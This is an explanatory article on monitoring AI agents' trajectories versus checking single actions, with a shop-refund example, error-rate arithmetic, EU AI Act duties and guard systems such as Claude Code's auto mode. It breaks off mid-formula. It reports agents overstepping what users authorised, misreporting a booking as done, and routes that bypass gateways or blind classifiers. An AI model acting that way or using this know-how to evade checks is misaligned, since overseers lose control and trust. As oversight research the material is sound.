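# Trajectory-level monitoring and event-triggered enforcement for AI agents

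## What is the difference between checking an action and monitoring a trajectory?

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a shell, a browser or a payment system. There are broadly two ways to keep an agent from doing damage. Event-triggered enforcement responds when a single identifiable event meets a rule's condition, such as a forbidden command or a payment above a limit. It may block the event or act on it afterwards. Trajectory-level monitoring repeatedly assesses the steps so far, as the agent works, to judge where they are leading. The distinction matters because an agent can cause harm through a series of steps that each look acceptable.

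### Agents, tool calls and trajectories

A language model only produces text. The software around it, which Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls the agent harness, takes in the task, carries out the model's requests and returns the results. For example, the model might write a request to refund $45 on an order. The harness passes the request to the payment system, and the system's confirmation becomes part of the text from which the model produces its next request. Each request to act on something outside the agent is a tool call. Some tools only fetch information, and others change things, by sending an email or updating a customer record. An agent can also call another agent as a tool, as OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* explains.

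The order of an agent's calls is not fixed in advance. In *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026) describe a customer-service agent that retrieves a support ticket, looks up the account, drafts a reply, checks the draft against a policy and sends it. The same agent may take a different route on the same ticket next time, and they have seen routes ranging from a handful of steps to thousands. What an early step returns also affects the later ones. An email to an outside address is routine unless the agent read confidential data ten steps earlier.

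An agent's trajectory, also called a "trace" or "transcript", is the ordered record of what it saw, reasoned and did during a task. It includes the tool calls, their results and, if the developer keeps it, the chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers or acts). The record can differ from what happened in the world. In Anthropic's example, an agent reports that a flight is booked, but the airline's database contains no reservation. Anyone who judges the agent by its trajectory alone can miss the discrepancy.

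Suppose an online shop lets its customer-service agent issue refunds of up to $50 each without approval. One afternoon the agent makes forty refunds of $45, all to accounts that share payment cards or delivery addresses. The shop loses $1,800, although no refund broke the $50 rule. The rule would allow these refunds whether a fraudster had planted instructions in a support ticket or the agent had misread the returns policy.

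OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), which draws on the company's internal use of a long-running model, contrasts the question "is this action allowed?" with "what outcome is this sequence of actions working toward?" In the shop, the answer to the first question is yes for all forty actions.

### What is under judgement, when, and with what result

An action check is a rule, classifier or person that allows or blocks one proposed tool call before it runs. This definition combines three separate choices: what is judged (one action), when it is judged (before it runs) and what the response is (allow or block). A check that judges more than one action can still run before a tool call and block it.

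*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) draws a similar distinction between layers of human oversight. In the real-time layer, an overseer corrects or halts single outputs before harm occurs. In the systemic layer, developers look at aggregate behaviour, often over days or weeks, and retrain or redesign the system to prevent future harm. In a radiology department, for example, a radiologist fixes one report and a developer watches for drift. This scheme checks single outputs early and aggregate behaviour late, but software can also check the trajectory so far before the next action runs. *StepGuard* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains a single guard model both to audit completed trajectories and to check tool calls before they run. *DreamGuard* (2026) describes a guard that takes the trajectory so far and the next proposed action, then passes, blocks or holds that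 action before it executes. The guard uses a hold when evidence is weak or risk has built up over earlier steps.

So it helps to set the three choices separately.

Kaptein and colleagues write a policy as a function, π(A, P, s, Σ), that gives the probability that the next action would violate the policy. *A* is the agent's identity, *P* is the path so far, *s* is the proposed action, and Σ is a shared record of facts that no single agent's path contains. Ordinary access control uses only the agent's identity and the type of action. It returns 0 if the type is on the agent's list and 1 if it is not. The $50 rule also uses the amount, which is still part of *s*. A policy that uses *P* can count the refunds already made, and one that also uses Σ can connect refunds that different agents made in different sessions. Combining evidence across agents, sessions and shared infrastructure in this way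 is called system-level monitoring.

Even with all four inputs, the function checks only the next action against a policy written beforehand. Trajectory-level monitoring has a less precisely defined task, because the bad outcome may be one that no rule covers. In other cases, a rule exists but only the sequence of actions breaks it. *Securing Agentic AI* (Lotfi et al., 2026) gives two hypothetical examples, neither involving an attacker. In the first, an agent that schedules traffic on a 5G network gradually moves capacity away from the emergency services. Each move passes its local check, but the network misses its mandated recovery window. In the second, a hospital agent speeds up several discharges, each with a good justification, but together they violate the observation time that the care pathway requires.

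A judgement can come before an action runs, during the task, or after the task ends. Judging early is better for prevention, but it requires control of the environment where the agent runs. A company that rents an agent from a supplier may receive only logs, in which case, as Kaptein and colleagues note, it can detect violations but not prevent them.

When a test fails, the system can block that one call, pause the session until somebody decides, or report to a person while the agent keeps running. A penalty comes later, when a manager withdraws the agent's permissions or a regulator fines the company. *SARC* (Besanson, 2026), a proposed architecture for governing agents, requires every constraint to specify separately what it tests, where in the agent's loop the test happens and what the system does if the test fails. This helps because responses are easy to leave vague. Gaube and colleagues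 point out that intervention requires both the understanding to recognise a problem and the control to act on it. An alert is therefore only a report if the person who receives it cannot stop the session.

Familiar safeguards fall on these scales as follows.

| Safeguard | Unit | Moment | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission prompt | One tool call | Before it runs | Pause until a person approves or rejects |
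| Spending limit per payment | One payment | Before it runs | Block |
| Spending limit per day | Running total plus the next payment | Before the payment that would cross the limit | Block |
| Live transcript reviewer | Trajectory so far | During the task | Pause or alert |
| Log audit | One or many finished trajectories | Afterwards | Report, then new rules or permissions |
| Incident report | A known harm and the steps behind it | After the harm | Report, repair, sometimes a penalty |

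The permission prompt is the kind of action check most users know. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* describes a version in which the model can still decide that it needs an action, but the run waits for a person's answer. A classifier can replace the person, as in the setting that Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* describes, but the safeguard still checks each action before it runs.

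Two OpenAI monitors both judge whole trajectories but differ in when they run and how they respond. One, for the company's internal coding agents, reviewed sessions within 30 minutes of their end and sent suspicious cases to human reviewers, IT Brief UK reported. The other, which OpenAI described in July 2026, runs while the agent is working and can pause the session and alert the user.

None of these safeguards covers an action that bypasses it. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) lists fifteen routes by which an agent's decision can take effect. For instance, a gateway in front of remote tool servers does not record a network connection that the agent's own code opens directly. The shop would have the same problem if its agent could also issue store credit through a tool that has no limit.

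### Early for the action, late for the trajectory

Suppose the shop adds a daily cap of $1,000 on the agent's refunds. The first twenty-two refunds total $990. The twenty-third would bring the total to $1,035, so the cap blocks it before it is paid. This counts as prevention under the cap's rule, because the total never passes $1,000, but twenty-two fraudulent refunds have already been paid.

The phrase "after a violation" is misleading unless it specifies which violation. The cap acts before the cap itself is violated, but after most of the damage it could limit has been done. Besanson's design includes an auditor that runs after each action and before the next one. It cannot undo the fifth refund but can prevent the sixth, so it acts after a violation by a single action but possibly before a violation by the trajectory as a whole. Some controls are late by any measure. *When Agents Act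 Unwatched* (2026) mentions interfaces that request a required approval only after the payment or message has gone out.

The $50 rule allows all forty refunds because each is for only $45. A permission prompt brings in a person, who could notice much more, but only if the prompt shows more than an amount and a plausible complaint, and the same person handles enough of the requests to remember the card number. This is harder when there are many requests. Lotfi and colleagues observe that a single agent may issue thousands of tool calls while a human operator reviews a handful of decisions.

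A live monitor has access to the earlier refunds. If the account lookups returned card details, then by the sixth refund the trajectory contains six payments to customers with the same card. Pausing at that point limits the shop's loss to $270 and saves $1,530. This works only if the link between the accounts appears in the trajectory and all forty refunds belong to one session. The link may exist only in the fraud team's database. Customer service also often runs one session per ticket, which would produce forty trajectories with one ordinary refund in each, and only system-level monitoring would connect them.

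A log audit the next morning can draw on every session and the card records. By then the $1,800 is gone, but the shop may recover part of it and can withdraw the agent's refund permission before the afternoon. An incident report, which starts when someone in accounts notices the loss, will arrive last but may give the fullest explanation.

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) presents the choice as a dilemma. Continuously intervening on single actions takes away the autonomy that made the agent worth deploying, while intervening on aggregated patterns is too coarse for harms whose pattern becomes clear only after the fact. The first claim is hard to dispute for an agent that makes thousands of calls. The second holds for some harms, but for others the pattern becomes clear gradually. For example, two refunds to one card mean very little, six are odd, and forty need explaining.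 How much harm a monitor can prevent depends on how many steps remain when the pattern is clear enough to act on.

### Error rates, precision and lead time

Acting on a pattern before it is certain will sometimes be a mistake. For example, a school might have ordered forty faulty tablet covers through forty pupil accounts, all paid for with one card, and its refunds would look much like the fraud.

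Say the shop's agent handles 1,000 sessions, of which 10 are fraudulent. A monitor flags 9 of the 10 fraudulent sessions and 20 of the 990 honest ones.

- The miss rate is the share of harmful cases that a check or monitor lets through: 1 in 10, or 10%.
- The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags: 20 in 990, or about 2%.
- Precision is the share of alarms that are correct: 9 in 29, or about 31%.

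The monitor classified 979 of 1,000 sessions correctly, but two in three of its alarms interrupted an honest customer. Precision depends on how common the harm is as well as on the monitor, so a precision figure means little without the share of harmful cases. *StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) presents a test set for detectors of rogue coding agents in which 8.1% of the trajectories are rogue. At that rate, 81 of 1,000 sessions would be harmful. A monitor with the same miss rate and false-positive rate would raise about 73 correct alarms and 18 false ones, for a precision of 80%.

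Error rates also depend on whether they are measured per action or per trajectory, so one rate can't be substituted for the other. If a check wrongly flags 1% of harmless tool calls and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm over forty harmless calls is about 33%.

Lead time is the time or number of steps between an alarm and the harm it warns of. If the harm is a loss of more than $1,000, which the twenty-third refund would cause, an alarm at the sixth refund has a lead time of seventeen refunds. If the harm is instead the first fraudulent payment, the same alarm comes five refunds too late.

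Published figures need the same care. *Governing What You Cannot Observe* (2026) reports a scenario in which bias emerged gradually and no single request broke a rule. A continuous monitor intervened at operation 300. The paper's headline lead time of 108 operations is measured against another detector, a statistical test comparing one segment with the rest, which would have fired at operation 408. Without the intervention, the projected trajectory would have left the acceptable region at about operation 481, so the monitor's lead over that event was about 181 operations.

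Felicia and colleagues give the plainest argument for measuring when a detector raises its alarm. Two detectors can have the same 90% accuracy even though one raises its alarm at step 4 of 20 and the other at the final step. Their measure counts from the first rogue step. An alarm earns credit if it comes at that step or within the next three, and an earlier alarm counts as false because the agent had not yet done anything wrong. This suits a trajectory with a clear turning point, such as the command that deletes a database. It is harder to apply to forty refunds of $45, because somebody must first decide which refund was the rogue step.

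## Why do most safeguards and rules respond only after a violation?

People tend to build safeguards around violations that are easy to check. It is easy to see that a $51 refund breaks a $50 limit, but much harder to decide where in a series of forty $45 refunds the agent went wrong.

Some safeguards do act before a violation. The shop's daily cap blocks any payment that would exceed it, and some laws apply even earlier. The EU's AI Act, for instance, relies heavily on assessing risky systems before companies sell them. Each of these controls checks something definite, such as a payment or a technical file, against a written condition. None of them assesses where a task in progress is heading. Safeguards can therefore stop a single action before it breaks a rule, but they mostly respond to harm from a whole sequence of actions only after it has happened.

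### Why people wait for an event

*Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska et al., 2026), a report on a workshop of thirty experts, argues that accountability requires a definition of a breach. Without stated limits on what an agent may do, an organisation cannot measure compliance or attribute fault. It is hard to define when a series of actions is heading towards harm, and harder to prove it. If a shop pauses its agent at the sixth refund, its only evidence is a few odd payments and a forecast. The need for proof explains why people start with rules about single actions, but some rules about sequences are also easy to write and check. For example, a shop can cap refunds per card per week, and anyone can verify a breach of that cap.

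Stopping someone who has broken no rule also takes authority and a reason. The July 2026 amendment to the AI Act (published on EUR-Lex), for example, requires the European Commission's AI Office to have reasonable grounds to suspect non-compliance before it opens an investigation. Where national law requires a judge to authorise an on-site inspection, the judge checks that the measures are neither arbitrary nor excessive, and may ask for the Office's grounds for suspicion. The Office must also send a company its preliminary findings before finding the company in breach.

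These protections exist for people and companies. An agent has no such protection from its owner, so the shop can pause its own agent on a hunch, though this will annoy some customers. The need for a justification constrains regulators much more than firms. Inside a firm, the usual obstacle is that nobody is responsible for oversight. Gaube and colleagues insist that somebody has to assign it to named people and train them.

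Early alarms rest on less evidence, so more of them are wrong. Suppose that 1 in 100 of the shop's sessions is fraudulent, and that each further refund to the same card is four times as likely in a fraudulent session as in an honest one. If each refund counts as independent evidence, the chance of fraud is about 4% after two refunds to one card, 14% after three, 39% after four, 72% after five and 91% after six. A manager who wants to be 90% sure has to wait for the sixth refund. Acting at the fourth would save $90, but about three in five of the customers interrupted would be honest. These numbers are made up, and a real shop would have to measure its own. But even the cautious manager can act before most of the harm is done, with thirty-four refunds still to come.

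Responsibility is easier to assign after a loss, when investigators can work back from an amount, a date and usually a complaint. Before a loss, the shop, the agent's supplier and the developer of the underlying model can each expect one of the others to act. Investigating afterwards is less effective with agents than it used to be. Jenkins and colleagues note that one workflow may combine a base model, plug-ins, a retrieval system and sub-agents from different companies, and that the company investigating may not hold the logs it needs. They want researchers to work out in advance who must monitor, who must intervene, and when those duties pass to someone else. Drivers already have a similar duty to guard against collisions before one happens.

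Finally, ordinary software logs record events but not their purposes. The payment system's log shows that $45 went to a certain account at 14:07, but not why. A developer can keep much more about an agent, including its chain of thought, but more records do not always improve understanding. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* gives the example of a system that produces a million correct, machine-readable justifications that no human can read. Fuller records also reduce privacy. Jenkins and colleagues point to a medical agent that must be auditable because its errors could be catastrophic, but whose audit trail may contain intimate details about patients. They suggest layered audit trails and role-based access, though somebody still has to decide how much to keep.

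### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act is the most prominent attempt to turn oversight of AI into legal duties. It distinguishes the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, from the deployer, which uses it. The duties below all concern high-risk systems, which are either for listed uses, such as recruitment and education (Annex III), or are regulated products or their safety components (Annex I).

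Many agents fall outside both groups. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) concludes that most agents are AI systems under the Act but not necessarily high-risk. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) sorts common agents by the rules they trigger. A customer-service agent that issues refunds mainly faces transparency and data-protection rules, unless it feeds into credit or insurance decisions. The shop could lose its $1,800 without triggering any of the four articles discussed here. An agent that screens CVs and drafts rejections is high-risk, so it makes a better example.

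| Article | What sets the duty off | Who acts | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14, human oversight | Putting a high-risk system on the market | Provider, by designing for oversight | Before sale, for the whole period of use |
| 26, deployer monitoring | Using the system | Deployer | Continuously |
| 26, suspected risk | Reason to think that normal use may create a risk | Deployer, by informing others and suspending use | Without undue delay |
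| 26, serious incident | Identifying the incident | Deployer, by informing the provider first | Immediately |
| 72, post-market monitoring | Having a high-risk system on the market | Provider | Continuously, over the system's lifetime |
| 73, serious-incident report | A serious incident with a likely causal link to the system | Provider, then the national authority | Within 2, 10 or 15 days, then 7 more for the authority |

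Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight even when no rule has been broken. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* quotes it as requiring that overseers be able to watch for "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance", override the system's output and stop the system. The paper argues that an agent's unexpected performance depends more on its trajectory than on any single action. That reading is reasonable, but Article 14 doesn't specify how often anyone must check. It requires oversight in proportion to the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. Even if a provider builds a good monitoring dashboard, the employer could open it only once a month.

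Article 26 of the Act requires deployers to monitor the system on the basis of the provider's instructions (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 26*). If they have reason to think that using it as instructed may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must tell the provider or distributor and the authority, and suspend use. This is the Act's clearest requirement to stop before harm occurs. For example, an employer who notices that the agent rejects a growing share of older applicants shouldn't wait for a lawsuit before acting. But the employer has to suspend the whole system, and the paragraph doesn't provide for pausing a single doubtful session.

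After a serious incident, deployers must inform the provider "immediately", which the European Commission interprets in its draft guidance as within 24 hours, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025). Deployers must also keep logs for at least six months, according to the Commission's *Article 26* summary. Six months may be too short to compare one graduate-hiring season with the next.

Article 72 explicitly requires continuous monitoring. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 72*, providers must "actively and systematically" collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime to evaluate whether it still complies with the Act. But the duty applies to the product as a whole, and the provider may depend on deployers for the data. A provider could meet it with something like the morning log audit, without monitoring any task live. The July amendment also removed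 the Commission's power to impose a common template for the monitoring plan. The Commission must instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by September 2027.

Article 73 is the only one of the four that applies only after something has gone wrong. A serious incident directly or indirectly causes death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. *Article 73*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires the provider to report such an incident as soon as it has established a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The deadline is normally 15 days after the provider or deployer becomes aware of the incident, but 10 days for a death and 2 days for a widespread infringement or a disruption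 of critical infrastructure. The provider may send an incomplete report first. It must then investigate, and it may not alter the system in ways that could spoil the evidence before telling the authorities.

The national authority has seven days from the report to take appropriate measures. In an ordinary case, it could therefore act 22 days after the provider learned of the incident without anyone missing a deadline. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* lists early detection of risks among the aims of Article 73. A report can come early enough to help the next employer that uses the same agent, but only after the incident has affected the applicants in the first case.

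### Which of these duties apply now

As of December 2026, Articles 14 and 26 do not yet apply, because the July amendment postponed the part of the Act that contains them (Chapter III, Sections 1 to 3). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems for the uses listed in Annex III, including recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to systems in Annex I products. The legislators cited late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities.

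It is less clear when Articles 72 and 73 start to apply. The outline beside the European Commission's *Article 72* places post-market monitoring in Chapter IX, which the amendment did not postpone. The list of exceptions in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* gives no special date for that chapter either, so on a literal reading it has applied since 2 August 2026. The law-firm briefing *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the same start date for everything the legislators had not postponed, though it names transparency as the main new burden. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, instead tells firms that incident reporting will begin in December 2027 or August 2028, along with the other high-risk rules.

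The central bank's dates are probably the better guide to practice. The rules that classify a system as high-risk are among the postponed sections, and a duty to report incidents with high-risk systems is hard to apply until those rules take effect. The amended Article 111 also supports those dates, because it exempts operators of high-risk systems already on the market when the high-risk rules start, unless the system's design changes significantly afterwards. (Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by August 2030.) On a plain reading, a private employer's recruitment agent that went on sale today and kept its design might never come under Article 73. A court could read the provisions differently, but for the most part, European law probably does not currently require companies to monitor their agents' trajectories.

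### What a regulator can see

Even if all four articles were in force, Gardhouse and colleagues argue, mechanisms for intermittent oversight would leave regulators without suitable tools to oversee agents and intervene when necessary. In their account, the Act assumes that a system has clear boundaries when it goes into use, that its risks stay fairly stable, and that each company involved has a well-defined role, but agents strain all three assumptions.

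One example is an office vending machine that Anthropic had its model Claude run for a month. The agent found drinks that staff wanted, but it also sold novelty metal cubes below cost, gave steep discounts to people who asked, and ended the month at a loss. An improved version at the *Wall Street Journal* lost over $1,000 and gave away a games console. The damage was trivial, and no single error accounts for it. If a high-risk agent failed in the same gradual way, the authority would have nothing to examine until a company suspected a risk, reported an incident or answered a request for information.

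The July amendment strengthens requests by letting the AI Office order a company to give access to its AI systems and to retain data. The Office can also use its powers before it opens a formal investigation. These powers cover agents whose provider also developed the underlying model, with several exceptions, and AI systems in the largest online platforms and search engines. An agent that a small firm builds on someone else's model normally remains under a national authority's supervision.

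Access to the company may not be enough, either. Jenkins and colleagues observe that a human supervisor may see only an agent's final output and miss the decisive event, which happened earlier in a tool call or a delegated subtask. If the deployer's own staff can miss it, a regulator reading a quarterly summary has little chance of catching it. In April 2026, Nannini and colleagues found that the AI Office had published no guidance specific to agents. They also conclude that a high-risk agent whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace cannot currently satisfy the Act's requirements. If that is right, the Act is fairly strict about such agents on paper, but the same drift that puts an agent in breach also makes the breach hard to detect.

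A regulator could require companies to run trajectory monitors and then inspect how well the monitors work, much as financial supervisors inspect a bank's controls without watching each payment. Having regulators read every session would be expensive, and for a recruitment or medical agent it would be a serious intrusion.

### Is there a choice only between hovering and hindsight?

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* explains late oversight without relying on any particular law. Its example is a secretary agent that handles dozens of messages an hour for the head of a research group. If she approves every reply, she is doing most of the work herself again, and people who approve things all day stop reading them. If she reviews the overall pattern at the end of the week, she may find that most of the requests the agent declined were from students seeking supervision. Each refusal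 had a good reason, because the requests came at short notice and clashed with commitments to journalists and collaborators, but together the refusals neglect students in a way she would never have chosen. In a second version, the agent forwards an unpublished manuscript to half a dozen people, each with a plausible claim to see it, until confidential work is circulating widely.

To remedy this, the paper proposes doing much of the human work before the agent starts. It borrows from the engineer Thomas Sheridan, who divided the supervision of automated machinery into planning the task, teaching it to the machine, monitoring, intervening and learning from the result. As automation increases, it gets harder to monitor and intervene without defeating the purpose of automating, so the paper puts more weight on planning, teaching and learning from the result. The user writes a "normative agenda"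 with four kinds of content: the purposes of the delegation, the limits on what the agent may do, the considerations it should weigh when the rules don't settle a case, and the conditions under which it must hand control back. For the secretary agent, one consideration might be that supervision takes priority over press enquiries. The user later inspects what the agent did, finds what the agenda left out and revises it.

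For this to work, the system has to represent reasons that allow exceptions, keep records that somebody can compare with the agenda, and apply revisions promptly. The paper acknowledges that agendas and inspection records can satisfy an auditor without changing anything, and that the routine takes a lot of the user's attention. The account covers one person supervising agents, and leaves organisations and groups of negotiating agents for later. Evidence from deployed agents suggests that they do not yet meet the requirements. If so, the paper recommends deferring high-risk deployments rather than relaxing the requirements. It also holds the user answerable for harms within her role even if she took every reasonable precaution. She then owes the student an explanation, though not necessarily an admission of fault.

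The dilemma behind all this leaves out some options, because a system can monitor an action without stopping it. A person reviewing a draft reply has to delay it while she reads, but software can read every action and interrupt almost none. After each new refusal, a monitor on the secretary agent could compare refusals across groups of correspondents and raise the matter on Tuesday instead of Friday. An intervention also doesn't have to stop everything, since a system can hold only the actions that depend on a doubtful one.

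The remedy relies on this missing option. The paper's conditions for handing control back include trajectory-level indicators of drift, which a trajectory-level monitor has to calculate while the agent is working. The paper doesn't contradict itself, because it presents advance specification and reactive intervention as complements. But its opening choice, between approving single actions and reviewing patterns too late, describes an overseer without such a monitor.

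Two parts of the argument still hold. First, a monitor needs a standard. The calendar doesn't show that students matter more than journalists, so until the group leader writes this down, there is no particular reason for a monitor to count refusals to students separately. Second, some patterns become clear too late. If the agent declines 30% of all requests, it will decline three student requests in a row by chance about 3% of the time, and a monitor that tracks dozens of groups will record such runs regularly. If students send only three requests a week, the monitor can't gather enough evidence before the harm occurs. A line in the agenda telling the agent to ask before it declines a student would help more than any alarm.

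### When the sequence is the offence

Lawmakers have sometimes dealt with harmless-looking steps by prohibiting the sequence. US banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000, and they add together a customer's deposits from the same business day. A customer can avoid the report by spreading the money over several days. In 1986 Congress made this a crime, known as structuring, when the customer does it to evade the reporting rule. Four deposits of $9,000 on four days, each lawful by itself, are together a federal offence if made for that purpose, even if the customer earned the money honestly.

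A legislature can define a bad sequence of actions precisely enough to convict people for it. But prosecutors also have to prove purpose, because a café owner who happens to take in $9,000 a day can make the same deposits as an offender. When the US tax service acted on the pattern alone, it seized the accounts of small businesses whose deposits seemed to be split to avoid reporting but whose money turned out to be legal. Congress restricted such seizures in 2019.

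The shop could copy the rule and forbid its agent to split refunds to stay under $50. It would then have to establish the agent's intent, which would be difficult if the agent had simply misread the returns policy. The shop could instead ignore intent and cap refunds per card, but the cap would also block refunds to the school with forty faulty tablet covers.

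## How well do checks on single actions work?

Checks on single actions work very well when someone has written down exactly what the agent may do, and much less well when those rules have to be inferred.

### Written rules

The simplest action check is a short rule. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) describes a language in which each rule has a trigger, a condition and a response. In its example, when an agent with access to a bank account is about to make a transfer, and the recipient is not a verified family member, the agent pauses and asks the user. A transfer to the user's son Bob goes through without a question, but one to a new colleague called Bob prompts the agent to ask. Other rules can stop the agent, carry out a preset action or make the model re-examine its plan.

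Wang and colleagues tried such rules on three kinds of agent. One controlled a household robot and was sometimes told to do dangerous things, such as pour water onto a laptop. One rule let it pour only onto items on a list of things that may get wet, such as houseplants. Without rules, the agent completed 79% of the tasks that involved breaking or dropping things. With rules, it completed none of the dangerous tasks in any of ten hazard categories, and its success on safe tasks fell only from 59% to 54%. Other rules intercepted over 90% of a coding agent's risky programs and kept a driving agent within the law in all eight traffic scenarios, and each check took milliseconds.

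These results are close to a best case, because the researchers wrote the rules from descriptions of the same hazards used to test them. Rules written by OpenAI's o1 model caught 87% of the risky code and prevented violations in five of the eight traffic scenarios.

In *LeanGuard*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) go further and prove that their checker applies its rules correctly. They write the rules in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can verify proofs. A tool call runs only if at least one permission covers it, every relevant requirement holds, no prohibition applies and the check itself runs without error, so missing data blocks the call. The checker takes its facts from the company's own records, so an agent can't satisfy a rule by claiming that the customer has agreed.

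They tested this guard in simulated customer service for a shop, an airline and a phone company, with five fairly small Qwen models as agents. Without the guard, the agents made at least 33 calls that violated the policy and changed the company's records. With it, they made none. That is expected, since the guard blocks calls using the same policy that defines the violations, so its effect on task completion is more informative. Agents completed 72.7% of tasks without the guard and 70.9% with a guard that explained its refusals, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When the guard refused without explaining, agents completed 68.9% of tasks and were more likely to keep retrying the same call.

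The guard's effect on legitimate tasks also depends on what the policy forbids. In a second test, attackers tried to make the agents misbehave, and the guard let agents read records but not change them. The guard cut the success rate of direct attacks from 57.9% to 5.9%, but the agents' success rate on legitimate tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%, because many of those tasks required a change. At the phone company, where few tasks required changes, the guard cut the attack success rate from 55.1% to 2.4% without reducing success on legitimate tasks. The guard helped much less when the harm was in the agent's answer rather than in a tool call. Those attacks succeeded in 30% of customer-service and travel episodes with the guard and 41% without it.

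The proof covers only the rules as written. Sankar and colleagues drafted their rules with a language model's help and corrected them by hand. A proof would not reveal a rule they forgot. For example, proving that the online shop's checker enforces its $50 limit would not have stopped the forty refunds.

### When a check makes the agent more successful

*Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) describes a case in which safety checks made an agent more useful, though people often assume they do the opposite. The airline agent used booking tools that accept any well-formed request, even if the airline's policy forbids it. For example, the agent could cancel a non-refundable ticket and report success. In 78% of the agent's failures, the database ended up wrong without any tool reporting an error.

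Reddy and colleagues added four simple checks that each compare a proposed change with the booking database. Refusing a wrongful cancellation, which would usually ruin the task, leaves the booking intact and gives the agent a reason to try something else. The success rate of GPT-4o mini, a cheap older model, rose from 29.6% to 42.0% over 50 tasks with five attempts each, and a repeat with fifteen new attempts per task produced almost the same gain. The newer GPT-5.2 also improved, from 61.2% to 71.6%, though nobody has repeated that test.

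Nearly all of the gain came from one check, which tests whether a booking is eligible for cancellation. It fired 161 times and was right every time. Another check was right only 5% of the time, so a company should audit each rule separately. The checks added little in a retail test where the tools already blocked forbidden requests.

Someone has to think of a rule before a check can enforce it. Nguyen, Miculicich and colleagues (2026) point out in *VEPA* that safety policies are rarely complete before an agent goes into use. In their system, a language model proposes new rules after each batch of mistakes, a conventional program rejects any that contradict existing rules, and a rule takes effect only when enough cases support it. The system's rules always give the same answer to the same facts, but a model may have to extract those facts. If the model misreads confidential data as public,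 a ban on emailing confidential data to outsiders won't stop the agent from sending it.

### A classifier in place of the user

Listing everything a programmer might reasonably want from a coding agent is much harder than writing down an airline's cancellation policy, so developers of these agents first left users to decide which actions to allow. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask before it ran most commands or changed files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports that users approved 93% of these requests, and the figure had risen to 97% by August. Most of the requests were probably harmless, but rates this high also suggest approval fatigue, the habit of approving without reading. Anthropic also reports that a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips nearly all permission prompts.

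Auto mode replaces most of these requests with an automated check. An action goes through up to four steps:

1. **Permission rules.** Reading and searching files needs no review, nor does anything that a narrow rule of the user's allows. Auto mode sets aside very broad rules, such as permission to run any Python code, because they would let the most dangerous commands skip the check.
2. **Edits inside the project.** These also pass without review, on the grounds that programmers can inspect and reverse them with version control.
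3. **Fast filter.** For everything else, including shell commands and web requests, a model gives a one-word verdict. Its instructions tell it to block when in doubt.
4. **Slower reasoning.** If the filter objects, the model considers the same action again, reasons in writing and makes the final decision.

Users can also forbid particular actions. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* explains that these prohibitions apply in every mode, including auto mode, which is now the default for new terminal sessions.

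The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tool results. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent couldn't talk the classifier into a bad decision, and the results because attackers plant instructions in them. Auto mode therefore judges each action in the context of the session. If the agent writes a script and runs it ten steps later, the classifier can take the script's contents into account. But because the classifier doesn't see tool results, if the agent cancels job "abc123", it can't tell whether that ID came from a database or the agent made it up. Anthropic has since supplied some of the missing context, such as whether a code repository is public.

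The classifier looks for dangers such as irreversible deletion, disabled logging and the use of passwords the agent happened to find. It then checks whether the user authorised the action. Anything the agent chose itself counts as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. For instance, "clean up my branches" does not authorise the agent to delete a whole batch of them.

After a block, the session continues, and the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer route without trying to get around the block. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in total, Claude Code asks for the user's input, or shuts down if it is running unattended. This fallback is a simple form of trajectory-level monitoring because it responds to a pattern of attempts rather than a single one.

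### Why most misses concerned consent

Anthropic first tested auto mode on three sets of actions. On 10,000 real tool calls by its own employees' agents, the full check had a false-positive rate of 0.4%. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send private data outside the company, and 17% (about nine) of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted. Because the last set is so small, the true miss rate for such cases could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

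The slower reasoning step blocks fewer harmless calls but lets more overeager actions through. The fast filter alone would have wrongly blocked 8.5% of the harmless calls, or about 850 instead of 40, but missed only 6.6% of the overeager actions. Anthropic accepted more misses to make the tool bearable to use.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. One user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the project's history. In other cases, the user had approved something similar earlier. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording the classifier's instructions, but every change did more harm than good.

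People have the same difficulty with vague instructions. If a manager tells a new employee to "sort out the tablet complaints", the employee might not know whether that covers forty refunds either, but can ask.

### Small error rates in long sessions

False blocks add up over a long session, even at a rate of 0.4%. If the check reviews 500 harmless calls and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false block is

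1 − 0.996⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 87%,

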